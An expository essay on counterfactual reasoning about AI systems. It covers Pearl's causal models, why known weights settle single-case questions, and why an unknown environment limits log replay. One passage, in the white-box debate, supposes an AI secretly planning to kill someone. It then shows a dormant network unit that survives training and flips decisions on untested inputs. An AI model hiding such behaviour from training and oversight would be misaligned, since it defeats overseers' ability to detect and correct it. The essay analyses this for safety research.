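# Known Weights and Unknown Environments: Where Uncertainty About an AI's Counterfactual Behaviour Lies

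## Counterfactuals, causal models and why data can leave them open

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. An example is "The patient took the drug and died, and would have lived without it." People who run or investigate AI systems also ask counterfactual questions. If an AI assistant deletes a customer's files, for example, the operator may want to know whether it would still have deleted them if the customer had worded the request differently.

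A well-known problem in the theory of cause and effect is that two accounts of how a system works can agree with every observation and every experiment and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case. A neural network seems to be an exception, because its owner has the exact arithmetic that produces its behaviour and can rerun it on any input. The problem may disappear for the network, or it may only move to the people and software the network interacts with, or to inputs nobody has tried. Which of these happens depends on what causes the problem.

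### Models made of equations

Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who began describing causes with equations in the 1990s. A structural causal model (SCM) has four parts: the variables it explains, the noise variables that come from outside it, an equation for each explained variable that gives its value as a function of its causes and noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two dice. The noise variables are the numbers rolled, U1 and U2. The explained variables are their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2.

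All the uncertainty in an SCM is in its noise variables, as Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) make explicit in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*. Once these variables have values, the equations determine everything else. In a medical model, the noise stands for whatever the equations leave out about a patient. It need not be random variation, and could be an inherited resistance that no doctor has measured.

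An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. If someone sees that the dice sum to 2, both dice must have come up 1, so their difference must be 0. But forcing X to 2, by announcing "two" whatever the dice show, gives no information about the dice, so the probability that their difference is 0 remains 1/6.

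### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: what we see, what happens if we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three for an invented drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and nobody else does. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population.

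At the first level, an analyst finds in the records that 74% of the treated patients survived, against 32% of the untreated, so the drug looks excellent. At the second level, 25% of patients survive if a health authority gives the drug to everyone, and 40% survive if it gives the drug to no one. The drug does harm on average, and the records didn't show this because doctors were choosing the right patients for it.

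The third level concerns people whose outcomes are already recorded. About 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it. Of those who went without it and lived, about 11% would have survived with it, so for most of them the doctors' decision was the right one. The first figure is $P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=0)$, the probability of survival (Y = 1) under treatment (X = 1) among patients who in fact had no treatment and died. The part after the bar makes it a counterfactual. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which usually concern future outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which concern events that have already occurred.

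### Computing a counterfactual

Given a complete SCM, there is a recipe for answering questions of the third level. Han and colleagues credit it to work by Balke and Pearl in 1994, and Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, give it in its usual three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to infer the noise values of the actual case, or at least how probable each value now is.
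2. **Action.** Make the change, by replacing the equation of the variable in question with the new value.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered equations forward with the inferred noise.

A forum post, *What is a counterfactual*, applies the steps to a casino game. A dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if her guess is within 1 of the roll. Mary guesses 2 and loses. Would she have won with a guess of 4? A guess of 2 wins on 1, 2 or 3, so the die must have shown 4, 5 or 6 (abduction). If her guess is changed to 4 (action), she wins on a 4 or a 5 and loses on a 6, so her chance of winning is 2/3 (prediction). Before the roll, a guess of 4 had only a 1/2 chance of winning. The chance is higher after the roll because Mary's loss rules out 1, 2 and 3.

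None of this takes an especially large amount of computation when the model is complete. Steps one to three can run together on two copies of the equations, one for the actual case and one for the imagined case, that share one set of noise variables. Han and colleagues proved that, with standard exact algorithms, the computing time is at most roughly the square of the time needed to answer the simpler questions on the same model.

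The casino calculation assumed that the die would have landed the same way whatever Mary guessed. Suppose instead that the dealer switches hands depending on the number the player picks. Then a guess of 4 would have meant a different throw. Mary's loss would be no evidence about how that throw would have landed, and her chance of winning would have been 1/2. Even a thousand observers, each at a separate table and free to choose the guesses, would record the same winning rates for both kinds of dealer, so they could not tell from their logs which kind they had faced.

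### Two models that no experiment can separate

A minimal example of this uses two variables, U and X, each 0 or 1. A fair coin sets U, and either an experimenter or a second, independent coin sets X. In model 1, Y = U. In model 2, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The table gives Y in every case.

| Coin U | Model 1, X = 0 | Model 1, X = 1 | Model 2, X = 0 | Model 2, X = 1 |
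| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a second fair coin sets X, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both models, so we can't tell the models apart by observation. We can't tell them apart by experiment either. Y is 1 half the time in both models whether we set X to 0 or to 1, and setting Y ourselves doesn't change X in either. These are all the experiments we can run on the two variables.

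Suppose that in a particular case X was 0 and Y was 1, and we want to know what Y would have been had X been 1. Both models make Y equal to U when X is 0, so abduction gives U = 1 in each. Changing X to 1 while keeping U at 1 gives Y = 1 in model 1 and Y = 1 xor 1 = 0 in model 2. Each model gives its answer with certainty, but the answers are opposite, and even unlimited experimental data cannot show which is right.

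Bareinboim and colleagues give the same example with the labels of X swapped: a patient took a treatment and died. A randomized trial has found that the treatment makes no difference to the survival rate, and two models fit this result. In one, the treatment has no effect on anyone, and the patient would have died anyway. In the other, it reverses the outcome for every patient, saving as many as it kills, and this patient would have lived without it. Anyone deciding who is to blame for the death needs to know which model is right, which can't be determined from the trial.

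We can think of the noise variable as picking a rule for how Y responds to X. If X and Y are both yes-or-no, there are only four rules: always 0, always 1, copy X, or reverse X. Model 1 is an even mix of the first two and model 2 an even mix of the last two. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, another forum post, reaches the same difficulty this way and notes that one could build a physical device to follow either mix or anything in between. For the coin, a device that behaves like model 1 in a share q of cases and like model 2 in the rest still gives Y = 1 half the time in every experiment, and the probability that Y would have stayed at 1 is q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the experiments put no limit on this probability, although in other cases they do confine the answer to a range.

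An experimenter could tell the models apart by observing Y in two runs with the same value of U, one with X set to 0 and one with X set to 1, but each new trial brings a new coin toss. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) states this limit as an assumption about the physical world, that a given unit, such as a patient, can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. Giving the patient an antidote and repeating the trial doesn't get round the limit, because the patient may have built up a tolerance to the drug by then and so counts as a different unit.

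### How far experiments do reach

Experiments can answer some questions at the third level. In the drug example, one such question is how many of the untreated patients, whether they lived or died, would have survived with the drug. When everyone takes it, 25% of the population survive. The records show that patients whom doctors treated and who lived make up 21.5% of the population. The remaining 3.5% must come from the untreated, who are 71% of the population, so about 5% of the untreated would have survived. This algebra is behind a remark in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) that experimental data can answer such group questions when the treatment has two values. The algebra no longer works when the question also conditions on the outcome, as the question about the untreated who died does.

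Careful experimental design can measure some counterfactuals that ordinary randomized trials cannot. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine auditors who suspect that an automatic speeding-ticket system penalizes red cars. A car's colour might affect its speed, because other drivers may react to it, and the auditors want only the effect of colour on the ticketing software. So they take the video of a blue car's drive and change the car's colour to red. The software then receives the colour from one "world" and the motion from another, a combination that no ordinary randomized trial would produce. This works only because the auditors can change what the software perceives without changing the car itself. Nothing comparable can be done with the coin. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) emphasizes that a counterfactual can have a definite value in the model even when no available experiment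 can measure it.

### Identifiability and the causal hierarchy theorem

Shpitser and Pearl call a quantity *identifiable* from a body of data, given a description of the models under consideration, if the data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the description. To prove that a quantity is non-identifiable, one only needs to find two models that fit the description and agree on all the data but disagree on the quantity. The two coin models are such a proof for data that include every possible experiment.

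Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin example is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns SCMs with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. For almost all of them, complete knowledge of the answers at one level does not determine all the answers at the level above. Observations leave some interventional questions open, and experiments leave some counterfactual ones open. More data from the lower level would not settle these questions, and neither would more computing power. "Almost all" means that if an SCM were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that two of its levels collapse into each other would be zero. To prove the result for experiments and counterfactuals, one takes a model, finds two settings of the noise that lead to different responses, and swaps those responses a small fraction of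 the time. The swaps can be chosen so that every experimental result stays the same while some counterfactual probability changes.

The theorem has two limits that matter for machines. The first is that "almost all" allows exceptions. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which X is a coin and Y copies it. An experimenter who sets X to each value finds that Y always matches it, which leaves no room for a hidden coin to affect Y, so the experiments determine every counterfactual. The same is true of any process whose inputs fully determine its output, provided that somebody has tried all the inputs. Such processes have probability zero when models are drawn at random, but engineers don't draw their machines at random, and a computer program that uses no random numbers is a process of this kind.

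The second limit is that the theorem concerns what data alone determine. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as a general ban on causal inference, since most of the field consists of adding assumptions to data and seeing what then becomes identifiable. In the coin example, it is enough to make the modest assumption that raising X from 0 to 1 never lowers Y. Model 2 breaks this rule whenever U is 1, and every blend of the two models breaks it too. Only model 1 remains, so Y would have stayed at 1. Someone who can read the equations needs no such assumption, because they already know which model is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues write that where scientists have worked out the mechanisms themselves, as may be feasible in molecular biology or Newtonian physics, they can "read off" any causal information they like, by calculation or simulation.

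So non-identifiability comes from what an observer knows, not from the process itself. Looking inside the box doesn't change how the coin and the xor behave. But someone who has seen the wiring can say what Y would have been, which an outsider can't do even with a perfect experimental record.

Someone who trains a neural network on a system's data still doesn't know which equations produced the data. Some researchers use networks as the equations of a structural causal model (SCM) of a system such as a hospital or an economy, and fit them to its records. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a general method, for models with multidimensional noise, of constructing other models that fit the observations equally well but give different counterfactual results. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test causal machine learning, reports an experiment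 in which the same kind of network was trained on each of two SCMs with identical observational data but different counterfactuals. The typical error on counterfactuals was 0.158 for one SCM and 0.583 for the other, apparently because the network learned the first SCM's structure in both cases. Users could not have detected this from the training data. These networks are guesses about a system whose equations nobody has, but when a network is itself the object of study, its equations are known.

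### A service seen only through its answers

A neural network is a function built from many simple arithmetic operations. Its architecture is the fixed layout of those operations, and its weights are numbers learned in training. Together, they define which function the network computes. A language model takes text as input and outputs a list of probabilities for what comes next. The sampler uses random numbers to turn those probabilities into one output. The environment is everything that supplies the model's inputs and responds to its actions, including users, tools and other software.

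Suppose a lender uses a language model that answers each application with "approve" or "refuse", and a customer can see only the answers. She tests two wordings of the same application, sending each thousands of times, and each is approved half the time. Last week she sent the first wording once as a real application, and it was approved. Would the second wording have been approved too?

She can't tell from her data whether the second wording would have changed last week's approval. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns the first answer on a list if the number is below 0.5, and the second answer otherwise. If the list always begins with "approve", the number that produced last week's approval would have produced an approval for the second wording too. If the second wording reverses the list, the same number would have produced a refusal. These two cases correspond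 to model 1 and model 2, with the random number as the coin. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a way to compute counterfactuals for a language model treated as a black box that only supplies samples. But by the same reasoning as with the coin, samples alone can't be enough, so any such method must also assume something about how noise turns into answers.

The lender is better placed because it can read the weights and the sampler's code. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how this can work for real models by writing the model and its sampler as structural equations, with the sampling noise as the noise variable. An actual text and its counterfactual version then come from the same noise.

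Even for the lender, an identifiable answer may be only a probability. Suppose instead that the first wording gets an approval 70% of the time and the second 50%, with "approve" always first on the list. An approval for the first wording shows only that the random number was below 0.7. The second wording would have needed a number below 0.5, so the probability that it would have succeeded is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. That figure is exact and unique, but the lender can give a yes or no only if it kept the random number. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) makes the general point that a language model's noise values can't be recovered from the model and the observed data alone, so they must be recorded during generation.

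A case rarely ends with one answer. After a refusal, the customer might have complained or supplied another document, giving the model a new input to respond to. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) puts a language model agent and its environment into one SCM, with separate noise for each. It replays the agent's own decoding under the changed prompt, but it has to estimate the environment's noise and pass it through a simulator. The lender's weights contain the equations for its model's answers but not for the customer's behaviour.

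## The view that known weights settle what a model would have done

An outside observer couldn't choose between the two coin models, but the lender doesn't have to make such a choice about its own model, because it has the equations on its servers. If having the equations is enough, the lender can find out what its model would have done in any particular case by running it.

### A network as a set of causal equations

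A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. So a unit's value is a fixed function of other units' values, as a structural causal model requires of a variable.

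Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, call this translation trivial. They treat the units as the explained variables and each layer's functions as the equations. Noise variables appear only at the start, where they stand for whatever in the world led to this input. An ordinary network contains no hidden variable like the coin, because once we fix the input, each layer determines the next, up to the output.

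Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use a causal model of a network that leaves out probability. The model is a list of variables with one function for each, and an intervention replaces some of those functions with constants. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the equations have exactly one solution, both before and after any intervention. Giving the network an input is an intervention on the input variables. A counterfactual about the network is then the solution to a slightly different set of equations, which a computer can find by working through the layers in order. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or manipulate exactly. An earlier version, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), describes the parameters as "perfect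 ground-truth knowledge" of the causal relationships between a network's components.

A language model can meet the no-loops condition even though each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the loops from recurrent networks, an older design that feeds its own results back in, by unfolding them in time. Each step gets its own copy of the units, so every arrow points from an earlier step to a later one. The same method works for a language model that writes 500 words, with the sampler's random numbers as extra inputs, though the unfolded model is enormous.

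### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units between the inputs and the output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$y = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 0.5$$

If y is positive, the network acts, for example by sending an email. Suppose the input was (1, 1). Then h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so y = 2.5 and the network acted.

To work out whether the network would have acted if x2 had been 0, we change x2 to 0 and leave x1 at 1. Abduction is trivial because the log contains the input and there is nothing else to infer. With the change, h1 = ReLU(0) = 0 and h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, so y = −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, and the network would not have acted. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect of a change as the output with the change minus the output without it, for the same original input. The effect here is −2.5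 − 2.5 = −5.

We can also intervene inside the network. Suppose we keep the input at (1, 1) but force h2 to be 1. Then h1 is still 1, y = 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the network doesn't act. Since h2 is 1 on the input (1, 0), we have in effect moved a value from one run into another, which researchers call an interchange intervention. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, only an intervention inside the network can make h1 and h2 both equal 1. Raghavan and Bareinboim's auditors needed a trick with a video to combine the colour of one drive with the motion of another, but someone with the weights can combine any parts of any runs.

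Abduction needs a record of the input as well as the weights. Suppose the log kept only the output, y = 0.5. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give that value. If x1 had been 1, the first would have become (1, 0), with y = −2.5, and the second (1, 1), with y = 2.5. Someone who knew every weight still couldn't tell whether the network would have acted. For a deployed assistant, the record has to include everything that went into the model, such as the operator's hidden instructions and any documents a search tool returned.

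### Networks that pass the same tests

We can add a third unit to the network, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), with an output weight of −10. It outputs 0 unless the inputs add up to more than 2.

| Input (x1, x2) | y in the first network | y with h3 added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 2) | 4.5 | −5.5 |

A tester who has tried only the four inputs made of 0s and 1s can't tell which network she has. Suppose she saw it act on (1, 1) and wants to know whether it would have acted if x2 had been 2. The first network would have acted and the second would not, so she can't answer from her test results, but anyone with the weights can calculate the answer.

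She is better off than the coin's observer because she can try (1, 2) and see the result. Here, knowing the weights only saves her from having to guess which input to try.

For questions about the inside of a network, though, access to the weights can give answers that no amount of testing could. Suppose we replace h2 in the first network with two identical units, each equal to ReLU(x1 − x2) and each with an output weight of −1.5. The new network gives the same y as the original on every input, so testing can't distinguish them. Neither acts on (1, 0), but they differ in what would have happened if one unit computing ReLU(x1 − x2) had failed and given 0. The original has only one such unit, so y would have been 0.5 and the network would have acted. In the new network the other copy would still have worked, so y would have been −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 and the network would have stayed inactive. This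 is much closer to the coin problem, since two models agree on all the data available from outside but give opposite answers to the counterfactual question.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that we can always eliminate the inner units by substitution, leaving the output as a direct function of the input. Both versions then reduce to the same formula, $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + 0.5$. This formula is enough for counterfactuals about inputs, but it no longer distinguishes one unit from two.

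### What the computation costs

With a complete record of the input, a replay takes about as much computation as the original run. The worked network takes about a dozen operations. A large language model takes far more, but its owner has already run that computation once.

Counterfactual questions are harder to answer when part of the record is missing or the system itself contains something unknown. Han and colleagues give the example of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits using one gate for the sum and another for the carry. One input is on and the other is off, so the sum should be on, but both outputs are off. To predict whether the circuit would work correctly if both inputs were on, an engineer has to work out how probable each fault is, because her wiring diagram doesn't show which gates are healthy.

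Han and colleagues answer such questions with a *twin network*, which joins the two copies of the equations through their shared noise variables. The observations go into the copy for the actual case, the intervention goes into the copy for the imagined case, and a standard algorithm computes the probability of the outcome there.

The computing time depends mostly on how densely the variables connect. The standard algorithms eliminate variables one at a time. Eliminating a variable requires considering it jointly with all its remaining neighbours, which then become neighbours of each other. (Two causes of the same variable count as neighbours from the start.) The *treewidth*, w, is the size of the largest group this produces, minus one, under the best order of elimination. A chain of variables has w = 1, while the network in the worked example has w = 3. For a model with n variables, the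 computing time grows roughly as $n \cdot \exp(w)$.

Han and colleagues proved that the twin network's treewidth is at most 2w + 1, and that this limit is tight. Because the time grows exponentially with treewidth, doubling the treewidth roughly squares the time. With yes-or-no variables and w = 10, for example, the exponential factor rises from about a thousand ($2^{10}$) to about two million ($2^{21}$). In their experiments on randomly generated models, the average gap was sometimes smaller than this worst case. So if these algorithms can tractably answer ordinary questions about a fully specified SCM, they can tractably answer counterfactual questions about it too.

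But the theorem compares two amounts of computation, and both can be too large to be feasible. A unit with k inputs forms a group of k + 1 variables, so the treewidth is at least k. In a dense network where each unit takes 1,000 inputs, even yes-or-no variables would give an exponential factor of at least $2^{1000}$, a number with more than 300 digits. Real units have far more than two possible values, and a 16-bit number can have 65,536. Han and colleagues prove a similar bound for a refined measure of treewidth that takes advantage of deterministic equations, but that measure also counts each unit together with all its inputs.

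None of this affects a replay with a complete record, because there is nothing unknown to average over. But if, for example, a page of the prompt is missing from the log, the exact probability that the model would have acted under a different instruction depends on every text that could have been on that page. An analyst can try a sample of plausible pages, but her estimate will depend on which pages she considers plausible.

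### The white-box argument

A 2023 dispute about AI risk was partly about how useful access to a model's weights is. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made what she called the white box argument. She describes the brain as a black box, because nobody can observe most of its activity or map the strength of its 100 trillion connections, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of its neurons. Parents and teachers therefore have to shape children from the outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Developers of artificial networks, she writes, have "full read-write access" to the internals, and can analyse and alter them as they like "at essentially no cost".

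Her main example is backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to work out how to adjust a network's weights. It computes, for every weight at once, how a chosen measure of performance would change if that weight were slightly different. In the worked network at (1, 1), raising the weight 2 by 0.1 would raise y by 0.1, because h1 is 1. Changing the weight −3 would make no difference, because h2 is 0. These are counterfactuals about the network. Training consists of computing a huge number of them and nudging the weights accordingly, which no one can do to a brain.

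Belrose and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, developed the argument in a joint essay called *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes a passage in which they point out that experimenters can reset an AI's memory each time, which makes experiments on it "perfectly reproducible". For counterfactuals, this is the most important part of the argument. A patient can't go through the same treatment twice unchanged, but a network with fixed weights can go through the same input any number of times. (Byrnes objects that this fails for a model that keeps learning as it works.)

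Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside the network. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thought that slow progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, undermined that hope. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to his later book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes efforts to understand AIs' internals as "still in their infancy". *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on work from 2025 and reports that AI companies projected it could take 5–10 years to understand model internals reliably.

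The two sides were partly talking about different things. Pope told Soares the argument was that optimizers with access to a system's internals control it better than black-box methods do, even if the person using them has no idea how the system works inside. He said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose wrote that the arguments hold as long as developers use optimizers of this kind, which update a model's circuitry directly, to align it. Byrnes suggested dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" and stating two facts everyone should agree on. The first is that developers can view every weight and activation of a language model and run gradient descent (the training method that uses backpropagation) on it. The second is that if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying, intuitive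 explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". By comparison, an aircraft's designers could quickly explain why it pitches left in thin air. One commenter, Kaj Sotala, expected a good theory and toolkit for answering such questions in less than a decade.

Soares's objection doesn't affect the claim about single cases. We worked out that y would have been −2.5 without knowing what h2 is for, and a computer can do the same for a language model that nobody understands. The lack of understanding matters when we have to choose which cases to run. Suppose an assistant deleted a customer's files after reading a prompt of 20 sentences, and an investigator wants to know which sentences led to the deletion. She can delete any sentence and rerun the model, but if the sentences interact she may need to try combinations, and there are about a million ways to choose which of the 20 to keep. Each rerun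 gives an exact answer for one case, but even after running all of them she would still need to find an explanation, and she wouldn't know what the model would do with other prompts.

The Stanford AI Lab blog makes a similar point with a network that adds three numbers perfectly. Anyone can follow its arithmetic, but that doesn't explain in human terms how it finds the sum. One hypothesis is that a particular unit holds the sum of the first two numbers. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, then copies that unit's value into a run on 1, 3 and 5. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 9 to 14, because 4 + 5 has replaced 1 + 3. That result would be evidence for the hypothesis, but full confirmation would require the same agreement on all inputs. The blog lists questions that people usually want answered, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly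 and whether it is safe to deploy. Most of these questions are about all inputs, so rerunning a single case cannot settle them.

Belrose's argument is weaker where it goes beyond single cases. She claims that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would detect this and almost surely make it less likely, because all of the AI's thoughts enter into the computation. The network with h3 shows a gap in this argument. If we train it only on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, h3 is 0 every time. Small changes to its output weight of −10 then have no effect on performance, and with the usual convention that ReLU has a slope of 0 at 0, backpropagation doesn't change any of the unit's other weights either. Training therefore leaves the unit unchanged, and it would still reverse the network's decision at (1, 2). Belrose's partial answer is that gradient descent tends to favour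 the simplest solution that performs well. For example, many training runs include a penalty on large weights, which would gradually shrink the −10. But this is a claim about what training tends to produce, and it needs its own evidence because it doesn't follow from read-write access.

### What the weights leave to others

The view is right that any single-case question about a network has a definite answer, which someone with the weights and a complete record can compute. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns what data alone can determine, and someone with the weights already has the network's equations.

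Questions about averages can't be answered from the weights alone, because the answers also depend on how often each input occurs. In the worked network, if x1 is 0 or 1 equally often, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the average y by 2.5, from −1 to 1.5. If x1 is 1 in 90% of cases, the same change with the same weights raises it by 4.5, from −2.2 to 2.3. The frequency of each input is a fact about the world. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' version of the model, it belongs to the probability distribution of the noise, which nobody can read from the weights.

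Even in a single case, changing an input to a network differs from changing the thing that the input describes. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts a person's income from education, socioeconomic status and job role. Education affects which job a person gets, but the inputs to an ordinary network don't affect one another, so changing the education entry leaves the job entry as it was. Rerunning the network after that change shows exactly what it would have predicted for a form with a different education entry and the same job, but not what it would have predicted if the person had actually gone to university, because that person might have had a different job. Reddy and colleagues add connections among the inputs to mimic the real-world effects. They have to learn the strength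 of those connections from data about people, and they assume that no unobserved factor influences several of the variables at once.

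## The view that the unknown part is the environment

Reddy and colleagues needed data about the world for their income model, and the same need arises whenever a model acts and something outside it responds. The owner of an assistant can calculate what it would have done next, but the weights contain no equations for the customer, payment system or website that would have responded. On this view, the unknown part of an AI system's counterfactual behaviour is how its environment would have responded.

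### Agent terms and environment terms

Suppose a customer tells a shop that her £40 kettle arrived broken. The shop's assistant looks up the order, and the database returns the record. The assistant issues a refund, and the payment system confirms it. The assistant tells the customer, and she thanks it. Given her first message, the probability of this sequence of events, or trajectory, is a product of two kinds of term:

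$$P(\tau \mid o_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) \; P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $o_0$ is the first message, $a_t$ is the assistant's action at step t, $o_t$ is what the assistant receives after that action, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before it. The agent terms, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$, come from the network and its sampler. If the assistant had a 90% chance of looking up the order, then an 80% chance of issuing the refund, and was certain to tell the customer, the agent terms multiply to 0.72. The shop can calculate this from the weights. To get the probability of the whole episode, the shop also needs the environment terms, such as how often customers reply with thanks, which it can only learn from the world.

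*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) expresses the same split as a structural causal model. The agent's action is $A_t = \pi(S_t)$, a function of the current state, and the next state is $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)$, where $U_t$ is noise. Many such models fit the same transition probabilities but give different counterfactuals. The coin problem now applies to the customer. Even if the shop knew exactly what share of customers answer a certain email, it wouldn't know whether this customer would have answered it.

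### Where the log stops being usable

The shop wants to know whether the customer would still have got her money back if it had instructed the assistant to ask for a photo before any refund. It adds the instruction and replays the episode.

| Step | What the log contains | What happens in the replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | Looks up the order | Looks up the order |
| Response 1 | Record of a £40 kettle | The same record |
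| Action 2 | Issues a refund | Emails the customer to ask for a photo |
| Response 2 | "Refund complete" | Unknown |
| Action 3 | Tells the customer | Depends on response 2 |

The replay can take the first response from the log. The assistant has sent the same query to the same database in the same state, and the noise is held fixed, so the response must be the same.

The log no longer helps at the second step, because "Refund complete" was the payment system's response to a refund that the assistant now doesn't issue. If the shop feeds this message in anyway, it will find out how the assistant reacts to a confirmation of something it never did. The replay needs the customer's reply to the email, but nobody ever sent her that email. Every later step is in doubt too, since the assistant's third action depends on her reply.

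The shop can still use the weights to work out what the assistant would do after each possible response from the customer. Suppose it would issue the refund with probability 0.95 if she sent a photo, 0.4 if she complained without sending one, and 0 if she never answered. If the chances of these responses are 70%, 10% and 20%, the probability of a refund is 0.705. If they are 20%, 10% and 70%, it is 0.23. The two results differ only because they assume different things about the customer.

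The change may not affect some later entries in a log. An exchange rate, for example, would have been the same whatever the assistant did. But the shop has to know this about the environment, because it can't learn it from the network.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon logs stop being valid for agents that fix software bugs. The experiment stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the software environment at that point, and let a different language model take over. With the early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in 74–77% of cases. When the same model continued instead, its first action differed in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other. The log remained valid for 3–8% of the remaining steps after an early switch and 34–39% after a late one. Replacing the model is a bigger change than adding an instruction, so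 a small edit to a prompt may leave more of the log usable.

Web agents can diverge just as fast after a smaller change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed an agent's chosen action from its list of options and then reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs. The pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half their words.

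Gonuguntla also tried predicting the result of switching models from the new model's own log on the same task. This shortcut predicted failure in all three cases where the switch led to a correct fix, and predicted success in two cases where the switch failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of these five cases. Because there were only five cases and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, the test is better evidence that predictions from logs can be wrong than of how often they are.

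For averages, there is a way to use logs without modelling the environment at all. Importance sampling gives each logged episode a weight equal to its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the old one. The environment terms are the same in both, so they cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}$$

The shop can calculate all these ratios. But as Gonuguntla points out, the method becomes unreliable over long episodes. If each ratio is only 1.1, fifty of them multiply to about 117, so a few episodes can dominate the average. The method also works only if the old agent sometimes did what the new one does. If the old assistant never asked for photos, the shop has no replies to reweight. Even when the method works, it gives the average result over many customers, so it can't show what this particular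 customer would have done.

All these difficulties disappear if the environment can be restored. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for diagnosing agents' failures in a deterministic environment whose state is ordinary data. The software re-executes the recorded actions and checks that every response matches the log byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue, with the environment responding to the agent's new actions. Gonuguntla's software environments were also easy to rebuild, and 707 of 708 matched the originals exactly.

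The unknown part is smaller than everything outside the network. A database or a code repository follows its own rules, so anyone with a saved copy can run it forward to see how it would respond. Nobody has a saved copy of a customer, so the customer's response remains unknown.

### The agent and its environment in one causal model

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, January 2026) states this split most clearly. In its example, an operator tells a language model in plain words how to configure a mobile phone network. The model turns the prompt X into an action A, the network returns measurements Z such as speeds and delays, and the model writes a report Y. A, Z and Y each have their own equation and noise.

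| Variable | Equation | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action, A | The language model's own | Recorded |
| Network measurements, Z | A simulator's approximation | Inferred |
| Report, Y | The language model's own | Recorded |

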